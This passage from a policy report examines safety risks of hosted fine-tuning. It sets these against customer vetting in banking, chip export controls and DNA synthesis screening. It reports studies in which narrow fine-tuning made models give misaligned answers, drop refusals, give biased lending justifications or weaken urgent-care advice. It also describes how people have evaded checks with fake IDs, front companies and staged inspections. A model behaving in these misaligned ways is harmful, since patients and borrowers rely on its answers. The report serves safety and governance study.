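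Other data can produce the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty while it was writing cut the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, which is still too high for a model offered to customers.

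An easier remedy is to stop training earlier. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code produced significant misalignment in only 28% of runs. The misalignment usually appeared near the end of training, and stopping early avoided it in 71% of cases. Training on reckless medical advice, however, produced misalignment in all 12 models tested. It appeared about 39% of the way through, and stopping early enough to avoid it always meant losing more than 10% of what the model had learned about the task.

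In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict which test questions it would give misaligned answers to afterward. The training also shifted that activity in similar directions for training and test questions, which may be how the effects of narrow training spread to other questions.

A clinic or bank would not deliberately train a model on reckless advice. The closest it might come is training on old sales calls in which staff routinely misled customers. None of these experiments used a company's honest records, so emergent misalignment is probably a smaller danger to end users than lost refusals. But it is harder to spot, because a company has little reason to ask its appointment assistant about unrelated subjects.

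### A clinic tunes its help desk

A clinic that is an existing Microsoft customer might tune GPT-4.1 on 8,000 old conversations with patients so that it can book appointments and answer simple questions about symptoms. Seth and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama 3.2 3B and 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. The model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a clinic that tested medical knowledge alone would have seen almost nothing wrong.

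| Check | Does it cover the clinic's tuned model? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4.1 | No, they describe the model before tuning |
| Microsoft's test before release | Yes, for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm |
| Microsoft's filters during use | Yes, unless Microsoft has approved changes |
| Refusal of dangerous medical requests | Only if the clinic tests it |
| Sound advice about urgent symptoms | Only if the clinic tests it |
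| Leaks of patients' details | Only if the clinic tests it |

The clinic would have to ask the original and tuned models the same questions and compare their answers, starting with how often each advises urgent care. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes a standard report for changes of this kind, using the example of a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. The clinic should also test cases in which patients contradict their own test results, and check that the advice stays the same when only the patient's sex or ethnicity changes.

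Privacy needs a separate test because, as Microsoft warns, a poorly tuned model may repeat its training data word for word. Microsoft makes customers responsible for removing personal information before tuning, so the clinic would have to remove it from 8,000 conversations full of names and illnesses.

A bank would need to test its model with questions about unfair lending. Seth and colleagues tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its score for decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524, and its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Because the original model already did this in most of its answers to those prompts, the bank would need the fair-lending test even without tuning.

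An end user, such as a patient, will probably learn very little about how a company has changed a model. Microsoft tells customers to give end users "clear and accurate information and guidance" about a tuned model, and to tell people who use applications built on the GPT-5 series that they are dealing with an AI system. It does not ask customers to disclose that they have changed the model.

A patient who gets dangerous advice can complain to the clinic, to the clinic's regulator, and, if the model has leaked personal records, to the data protection authority. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach can also complain to a national market surveillance authority. Complaining to OpenAI would achieve little, since Microsoft runs the model and does not share the conversations with OpenAI.

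### Why the clinic is not the model's provider

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, among other duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

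Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The clinic's model has the same N before and after tuning, so only the tokens matter. If each of the 8,000 conversations has 500 tokens and training makes three passes, D is 12 million. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4.1, but Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. On that assumption:

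- the clinic's job uses 12 million ÷ 15 trillion, or less than a millionth, of the original compute;
- the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, more than 400,000 times as many as the clinic used;
- at the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for tuning GPT-4o, crossing it would cost $125 million.

Even the 10 billion tokens in OpenAI's project for the legal software company Harvey would be only a five-hundredth of the threshold.

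A company that can't find out the original figure may use fixed thresholds instead. For the most capable models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. If GPT-4.1 had 200 billion parameters, which is a guess, the clinic's job would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/230,000 of that threshold.

Like other thresholds based on computing power, the criterion misses small tuning jobs that make a model much less safe. The Commission could still count such a job as a significant change, because the criterion is only indicative and the guidelines are non-binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* points out. Even if the company became a provider, its duties would cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

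The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that people use, and these are more likely to apply to the bank. Systems used to assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) explains that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. A bank that tunes a model to assess loans could therefore be responsible for the whole system without being the provider of the model inside it. These rules probably wouldn't apply to the clinic's help desk unless it also sorted emergency patients by urgency.

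Providers of high-risk systems will have to state how accurate their system is and how they measured it, but not before December 2027, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). Retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, so a bank that includes monthly retraining in that assessment can avoid a new one each time it retrains.

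Lawyers still disagree about how to distinguish a model from a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify modifications by kind, under which minor fine-tuning would be insubstantial, while heavier fine-tuning and jailbreaking would be substantial. This matches the danger better than counting operations, but a minor fine-tuning job that accidentally removed refusals would still count as insubstantial.

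### Contracts and courts

Microsoft's guidance leaves most of the work to the customer, who should choose the data carefully, test the tuned model on varied inputs, and monitor its answers. It also advises against using the model to diagnose patients or affect access to credit without meaningful human oversight. The guidance is not a contract, but a clinic that ignored it would struggle to claim later that it hadn't been warned. OpenAI's biology contract goes further by including an indemnity clause.

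Such terms settle who pays between the companies, but the patient never signed them and will normally seek compensation from the business that offered the service. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its automated lending models for unfair effects.

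Neither case was about a fine-tuned language model. They suggest that a company can't blame its software and that failing to test it can itself be an offence. They leave open whether a patient could also hold Microsoft or OpenAI liable, for example because fine-tuning removed the original model's refusals unusually easily.

### Which remedies would help

Mandatory retesting addresses the problem most directly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it after any fine-tuning, with a spot check of key safety scenarios as the minimum. A spot check is not enough, because results depend heavily on randomness in training and on the choice of test. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across training runs with the same model, data and settings. In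 a study by Seth and colleagues, a medically tuned Llama refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another.

A useful rule would therefore require several test sets, at least one from the company's own field, and a comparison with the original model. It would apply to every retraining, since each run produces a slightly different model. A small clinic could hardly do all of this alone, so the provider, which already holds both models, could run the general tests, and the clinic would supply the medical ones.

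After a bad result, a tuned model can be repaired, sometimes in seconds. One method cited by Seth and colleagues took 4.3 seconds to raise the clinical model's refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, with no loss of medical knowledge. A different patch at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and also ruined the model's medical score. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) copied the original model's internal signal for refusing into a medically tuned Llama 2, which reduced one automated attack's success rate from 31% to 4%. Only the provider can make such repairs to a hosted model.

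The clinic can change its training data. When Shi and colleagues drew half of the training examples from their safer set, the share of Llama's answers that were safe rose from 38.0% to 55.6%, and its medical score improved slightly. Paramkusham mixed in general-purpose safety conversations instead, and harmful compliance rose by 9.6 percentage points on average. Safety examples from the clinic's own field seem the better choice, but the clinic should test the tuned model whichever it uses.

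Filters that the customer can't remove give end users basic protection against obviously harmful content, but those filters would not catch a model telling a patient with chest pain to rest and call back on Monday.

Telling patients that the clinic has tuned the model would be very easy, but few patients could act on the information. It would be more useful to a hospital buying the product or to a regulator, especially if the company also stated which of the original developer's safety claims it had rechecked, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* recommends.

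A way to report harm to the developer would help most when the original model is at fault. The clinic can't easily tell whether a dangerous answer came from its own data or from GPT-4.1, but OpenAI could put the same question to the untuned model. If that model also gave a dangerous answer, every other customer would have the same problem. Patients often won't know which model they are using, and the platform may have kept no record of the conversation. Rather than have patients report directly to OpenAI, it would be more practical to give each conversation a reference number and require the clinic to pass serious complaints to Microsoft, which could remove personal details and forward them to OpenAI.

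## How well have customer checks worked in banking?

Banks have checked their customers for decades, but they have done poorly in independent tests. When researchers posed as customers, many firms asked for no proper identification, and banks treated risky and safe applicants almost alike. Authorities also recover only a tiny share of the money that criminals are thought to make. But the first check is only part of the process. Banks also monitor customers for as long as they hold the account, and report suspicions to a public authority. AI providers have copied the first check and some of the monitoring, but they have no such authority to report to.

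### How the banking regime works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body founded in 1989, sets the standards for customer checks in banking. Governments write the standards into national law, banks carry out the checks, and FATF periodically assesses each country.

When a small furniture importer applies for an account at an American bank, the bank identifies the company and the person applying, then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who own or control the company. US rules generally set the ownership threshold at 25%. If a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the importer, she indirectly owns 30% of the importer (0.6 × 0.5). The bank needs her name, even if the importer's papers mention only the holding company.

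The bank also rates the customer's risk. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) gives the example of someone who arrives at a branch with a suitcase of cash. That is legal, but the bank should ask for more proof of identity and for evidence of where the money came from, and it may have to refuse the account.

Once the account is open, software compares the customer's payments with what the bank expects. If the importer said it would pay two factories in Vietnam but starts receiving cash in six cities, an employee should investigate. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. The bank must keep the report secret from the customer. Regulators confirmed in September 2026 that the bank can still ask where the money came from, according to Morrison Foerster's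 *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

FinCEN can combine reports from many banks, each of which sees only its own customers. One FinCEN analysis covered 33,904 reports, which together described about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to online investment scams. The government can also fine a bank that doesn't monitor its customers or report suspicious activity, which gives the bank a reason to act against a profitable customer.

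### Researchers posing as customers

A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account, which makes it useful for hiding money. FATF's rules require that authorities be able to trace each shell company to its real owner. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms that sell these companies follow this rule.

In 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants from different countries and emailed 3,773 firms in more than 170 jurisdictions. Each consultant asked what it would cost to set up a company and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly varied the consultant's nationality and story, so some emails looked harmless and others suggested corruption or terrorism. They checked whether each reply asked for government-issued photo identification.

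EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by a network of political scientists, reports that 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that an offer to pay extra made firms less likely to comply.

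Many firms never answered, and some may have ignored emails that looked suspicious. Suspicion probably explains only a minority of the non-replies, because firms that did answer refused risky and safe customers at similar rates. The test was also lenient, since a firm only had to ask for a document, not show that it could spot a forgery.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with a pool of more than 6,000 firms. Countries had adopted stricter rules since the first round, but *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports no clear improvement and suggests that compliance may have fallen. The researchers did find some evidence that rules matter, since offshore centres, which had tightened their ownership laws under foreign pressure, did better in the first round.

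A related experiment tested banks, which governments regulate far more closely. The researchers set up 12 real companies with very different risk profiles and used them to email 12,000 banks and other financial firms asking for corporate accounts. The company's country and the wording of the email made almost no difference to whether a bank offered an account. The prospect of more business also had almost no effect, although the companies' stated turnover ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

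Findley and colleagues attribute this to scripts, the standard routines that large organisations give their staff. A clerk with a checklist can confirm that a file contains a passport copy and a registration certificate. Under the rules, the clerk must also judge whether this company, from this country, has a believable reason for wanting the account, and a checklist helps little with that. A developer that reviews fine-tuning applications by checklist should expect the same weakness.

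### How much criminal money the system stops

The most quoted estimate comes from Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), it is that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over 100 times what authorities recover. The largest banks may each employ more than 20,000 people in risk and compliance, according to an article quoted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, which campaigns against such rules.

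These figures are rough. Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings can't be definitive. Ledger Insights, a trade publication, compares an estimate by Pol of about 0.05% with a United Nations figure of about 0.2%, based on data from 2009. Nobody can count criminal income directly, but even if criminals made only $300 billion a year, a tenth of Pol's figure, authorities would still be intercepting just 1% of it.

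Pol's figures are good evidence that most criminal money gets through, but weaker evidence that the checks don't work, because seizing money is only one possible benefit. If a drug dealer has to pay a launderer 10% because no bank will take his cash, the rules have cost him money that seizure figures don't include. Police also use bank records to prove crimes in cases that don't involve recovering money. A fair test would compare crime with and without the rules, which is difficult because almost every country now has them.

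Official ratings are also inconclusive. CoinGeek, a news site, reports FATF figures in which 76% of countries had adequate rules on paper but only 21% were rated effective. Even the 21% figure may overstate effectiveness. *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* argues that FATF mostly rates activities, such as filing reports, and labels them outcomes. An AI provider could make the same mistake by citing the number of applicants it had screened as evidence that screening prevents misuse.

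### TD Bank and Bank of America

TD Bank's American arm pleaded guilty in October 2024 after failing at the later stages of the process. From January 2018 to April 2024, it did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and five of its employees helped one of them.

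TD Bank noticed some suspicious customers but told branches to stop filing internal reports on some of them, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. The article also recounts that customers moved more than $5 billion through accounts the bank had already decided to close. Better identity checks when customers opened accounts would not have fixed either problem.

TD agreed to pay more than $3 billion in total, according to ICIJ's *TD Bank hit with $3B penalty in U.S. money laundering settlement*. That was over four times what the three networks had moved. In October 2026 Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion, the Treasury's third-largest penalty, after those against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and TD, as Wiseman and Amiri (2026) report in *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine*. The bank admitted that it had wilfully broken the law. It had failed to report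 more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026).

Some of that conduct may predate TD's punishment, so the case is weak evidence on whether large fines deter banks. It does show how outside supervision works. The OCC, a federal bank regulator, had examined Bank of America and in December 2024 ordered it to correct late reports and weak customer checks. No comparable body inspects how OpenAI or Microsoft reviews its fine-tuning customers.

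### Hidden owners and AI-made documents

FATF (2026) published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December, based on a visit in March. It rated the country's measures highly or fairly effective on nine of 11 goals (Pycraft, 2026), but gave the lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership. FATF wants the US to fix the main gaps within three years.

The US began to close the ownership gap, then changed course. From January 2024, a new law required most small companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, and about 15 million domestic companies did so. The Treasury suspended the requirement for American companies in March 2025 and ended it permanently in August 2026. FinCEN plans to delete the information it holds on US persons, citing privacy and security. FATF estimates that the remaining rule covers 11,667 foreign companies a year, while the original was meant to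 cover 32 million.

AI providers face the same gap because state registries generally don't record who really owns a company. A provider therefore has to ask the applicant, and a front organisation will lie about who owns it.

Identity documents are also becoming easier to fake. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media investigated OnlyFake, a service that sold pictures of false identity documents for $15 and said it made them with neural networks. A 404 Media reporter used one to pass the identity check of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2024 FinCEN warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, especially false identity documents that criminals used to get past verification. One reporter's success doesn't show how often such fakes work, and checks have changed since, but at $15 a picture a rejected forger can afford to try again many times.

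A bank that accepts a customer's forged document can still catch them later by monitoring their transactions, while a fine-tuning provider that made the same mistake would have to catch them by examining the training data, the tuned model and its use.

### De-risking

A bank may be fined for accepting a money launderer, but if it refuses an honest customer, it loses only that customer's business. Banks have responded partly by "de-risking", which means dropping whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms, charities working in war zones, and banks in poor countries.

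In a hypothetical case, a money-transfer firm brings its bank $2,000 a year in profit before review costs, and a proper review of its business costs $5,000 a year. The bank loses $3,000 a year by keeping the firm, even if the firm is certainly honest. The review cost alone gives the bank a reason to close the account, and any risk of a fine strengthens that reason.

The best figures are for correspondent banks, which handle foreign payments for other banks. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that their number fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. The fall was steeper in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, so banks were responding to risk, but they judged it by country. An honest exporter in such a country therefore has as much trouble with foreign payments as a dishonest one. Banks also left some markets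 for ordinary commercial reasons, so risk doesn't explain all of the decline.

In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American nonprofits that work abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. US regulators have since tried to ease the pressure. In 2026 they proposed focusing enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, and in September they reminded banks that they may tell customers when an account closure relates to suspected fraud.

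The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning, where a small customer's job may cost a few dollars but an expert's review of it may cost a few hundred. A provider that has to review every customer will be tempted to serve only large ones, regardless of the risk small ones pose.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Bank | Provider of hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The amount, date and both parties of each payment | The training data, the grader, and requests and answers |
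| What counts as misuse | Crimes defined by law | Mostly the provider's own rules |
| Who receives suspicions | A national authority | No dedicated authority |
| Penalty for weak checks | Up to billions of dollars | Mainly damage to reputation |
| What can be undone | Authorities can sometimes freeze the money | The provider can switch off the model but can't recall its answers |

A bank learns almost nothing about the work behind a payment labelled "consulting fee", while a fine-tuning provider can see everything the customer wants to teach the model by example. But the bank can trace the payment to a named recipient, whose own bank should have checked them too. A provider that trains a model to write working exploits can't see whose computers the customer will attack.

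The law also gives banks a clearer standard than it gives AI providers. Handling money from fraud or drug dealing is a crime, and a bank needs only a suspicion to file a report. A customer who trains a model on crude language or the chemistry of poisons may be breaking no law. Each provider has to decide what to forbid, so one may refuse an honest customer whom another would accept.

The lack of an authority to collect reports on suspicious customers is probably the biggest gap that governments could close. A body like FinCEN could compare reports from every provider, which would have helped against the networks that copied Claude's answers. It would also collect sensitive material about people who had done nothing wrong, and providers that feared penalties would probably report too many customers. Without penalties, though, providers would have little reason to report a profitable customer.

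Offenders in banking and AI can differ in how often they have to succeed, and no authority could remove that difference. A launderer usually has to keep moving money, which gives the bank many chances to notice. If monitoring has a 1% chance of catching each payment, and the chances are independent, a criminal who makes 500 payments has about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of escaping notice. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer from a tuned model would escape the same monitoring 99% of the time. Banking is therefore a better guide to misuse that needs volume, such as copying a model or running scams, than to misuse such as getting help with a biological weapon.

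A provider that invites only a few hundred organisations can avoid the scripted checks that a bank with millions of accounts can hardly do without. That changes if the provider automates its access decisions, as OpenAI hopes to do increasingly for its cyber programme.

A provider could also test its reviewers as Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the banks, by having outsiders apply on behalf of invented companies, some plausible and some alarming. The useful measure would be the difference in acceptance rates between the two groups, because a provider can reach a high number of refusals by turning away almost everyone. In the bank experiment, that difference was close to zero. No frontier developer is known to have published such a test.

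## What do export controls and DNA synthesis show about checking a buyer's purpose?

Banks mainly ask who a customer is and where the money came from. Companies that export AI chips or sell made-to-order DNA also have to ask what the buyer will do with the product, as an AI developer does when it vets a fine-tuning customer's intent. Neither kind of company can reliably determine this from paperwork. US prosecutors have charged people with using false documents to move restricted chips to China, and in one test 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled orders they should have questioned. A stated purpose is better evidence when the seller can compare it with something hard for the buyer to fake.

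### How export control asks about purpose

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US controls on advanced AI chips. Suppose an American company wants to sell 1,000 AI servers to a new data-centre firm in a country where such exports need a licence. Five checks bear on what the buyer will do with them:

- The seller applies for a licence, which is government permission for a particular export. BIS can refuse it or attach conditions.
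- The buyer signs an end-user statement, which says what the servers are for and promises not to pass them on.
- The seller compares the names of everyone involved with government lists of barred parties.
- The seller looks for warning signs, known as red flags, and has to resolve any it finds before shipping.
- After delivery, an inspector may visit to see whether the servers are where the buyer said they would be.

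Several of a seller's duties depend on what it knows about the end use and the end user, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. A seller could therefore benefit from asking nothing, so BIS also forbids exporters to "self-blind". In Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS official chip guidance signals significant increase in compliance expectations* (2025), a former BIS official explains that a company can be penalised even for a violation it didn't know about.

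In May 2025 BIS published warning signs specific to advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS rescinds AI diffusion rule and issues guidance* lists several, including a buyer with almost no online presence and one that received no such chips before October 2022, when the US first restricted them. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI diffusion rule* adds deliveries to residential addresses and sudden jumps in orders.

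The electricity check may be the most useful of the new checks. BIS recommends asking whether a data centre has the infrastructure to run the servers it is buying, especially for loads above 10 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused*. A server with eight top-end chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need about 10 megawatts before cooling. A buyer whose building has an ordinary office's power supply can't be planning to run 1,000 servers there, even if it claims otherwise in its end-user statement.

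### Where the chips went

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four cases, filed between November 2025 and October 2026, involving about $974 million in restricted Nvidia chips and servers. Prosecutors have charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. They allege that the hardware took much the same route each time, in which a front company bought it legally from a US supplier, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent it on to China.

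The front company in the oldest case was Janford Realtor, of Tampa. A reviewer should question why a property firm wants AI servers, but a front company can choose a name that fits its order. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes relabelled goods, companies that appeared legitimate, and an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

Of the five checks, only inspection looks at what the buyer did, and two groups of defendants allegedly staged it. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they are accused of using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees,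 in connection with 74 servers sent to China. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports that this scheme involved forged documents and a fake data-centre audit.

In the Taiwanese case, some of the accused worked for the companies whose products they allegedly diverted, so a seller has to guard against its own staff as well as its customers'. Breaking US export rules is also not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to rely on other offences, such as breach of trust. A fine-tuning provider would likewise find it hard to enforce a customer's promise about purpose where no local law supports it.

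Most of these cases are still allegations, and they include only schemes that investigators found, so we can't tell from them how many buyers the rules deterred or how many chips got through unnoticed. Enforcement may also be too thin to give a good estimate. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the budget of the agency policing the trade is a fraction of the money involved in it. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) says that US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks.

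The government has responded by requiring licences in more places. The Commerce Department has said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will need one, with an exception for certain US-headquartered firms. Officials will review more sales as a result, but they will still be reading documents supplied by the buyer and seller.

### Why a remote service is different

Export law developed to control objects that cross borders. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre gets much of the benefit of owning them, though the chips never enter China. BIS cited access to such data centres as one reason for extending the chip controls to more countries.

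In May 2025 BIS also warned that companies may face enforcement if they give a customer access to advanced chips and know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in China or certain other countries (Mayer Brown, 2025). A cloud company that can't say where its customers are based is now a red flag for its chip suppliers. These rules partly serve the purpose of the proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers, which never took effect.

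The warning concerns who uses the chips. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the wording might cover a hosted job for a Chinese company, but BIS seems to have had in mind customers who build their own models. The warning would not require a provider to ask an American customer what a tuned model is for.

It is also easier for a seller to catch a lie about goods than about services. Moving servers takes trucks, ports and customs forms, and Taiwan seized 56 servers, worth over $15 million, at its border. An approved customer can send a tuned model's answers abroad in a second, or share a login, without shipping anything.

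On the other hand, a server maker usually can't monitor its servers after delivery, while a provider of hosted fine-tuning keeps the tuned model on its own computers. So the provider doesn't need to send an inspector, who might be shown dummy machines.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders and buyers

Biologists order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Nearly all of them use it for beneficial work, such as developing vaccines, but it could also help someone create a dangerous pathogen without a live sample. *Screening State of Play* (2024), which draws on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the field, describes the usual safeguards. Software compares each order with "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the supplier verifies the buyer's identity and connection to a trusted organisation. If a sequence matches, a staff member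 asks the buyer about the work and then ships the order or refuses it.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance from 2024. All four call for checking every customer's identity but checking purpose only when the order contains a sequence of concern, so most customers never have to explain why they are ordering.

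The US approach was voluntary at first. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this sale as one of several episodes that led companies to form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agree on common checks. Federal guidance followed in 2010, but it was not mandatory.

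Under the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House science office (OSTP) issued in April 2024, scientists with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that screened. The first stage, due on 26 April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and a second stage was to lower the threshold to 50 in October 2026. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

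The replacement framework came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It requires federally funded buyers to use approved suppliers, which must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers largely attested to their own compliance under the old framework, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The main change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards, verify the screening systems and run mock attacks on them.

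| | Status in December 2026 | Who has to follow it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |

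About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, so the new policy doesn't cover it. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the screening requirement to the whole market, and major American suppliers have endorsed such a law, partly because firms that screen now compete against firms that don't. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its share of the work on time.

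### The test of 38 suppliers

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether DNA suppliers would catch dangerous orders. Under FBI oversight, they ordered DNA related to the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it, according to DC Journal. The researchers made the result public in 2024. They concluded that nearly all the screening practices in use at the time had failed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

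Of the 38 suppliers, 13 belonged to the industry consortium, whose rules require screening. Twelve of those 13 shipped, as did 24 of the other 25. The numbers are too small for the difference between the groups to be meaningful, but there was no sign in the test that membership made these orders harder to place.

Some suppliers may have improved their screening since 2023, and the result doesn't mean that a criminal could have used what the researchers received. It also doesn't measure how often screening fails on ordinary suspicious orders, because the researchers were trying to evade it, though deliberate evasion is the more important case for a security check.

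The test covered only companies willing to sell to the researchers, and there are many others. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. A buyer turned away by one supplier can therefore look for another, just as a fine-tuning customer can look for another provider.

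*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and public information should stay vague enough that a bad actor can't tell which suppliers might let an order through. Keeping that information vague conflicts with the case for publishing how well each AI provider's vetting works. An independent tester could resolve some of the conflict by publishing industry-wide results and telling each provider about its own failures in private.

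### What it costs to check a buyer

Screening a customer costs far more than screening the DNA sequence they order. For gene-length orders, the average cost is £0.95 for the customer and £0.10 for the sequence, according to figures cited by Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. When the software flags an order, the customer check costs £73 and the sequence check £0.53, a ratio of almost 140 to one. A supplier that wants to save money will therefore be tempted to cut back on checking the buyer's purpose.

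Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do the routine part more cheaply. They gave five language models and two human experts the profiles of 41 real researchers, each paired with an invented order for a sequence of concern. The models and experts had to confirm each customer's employer and email address, check sanctions lists and look for relevant past work. The human checks took about 16 minutes and cost $14.04 per customer, compared with $1.18 for the best model followed by a short human review.

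At those rates, looking up 10,000 applicants would cost either about $140,000 or about $12,000. Both sums would be small for a frontier developer, so cost is a poor reason to skip the lookups. But these figures leave out any further correspondence with the customer, which a reviewer would need to settle most doubts about purpose.

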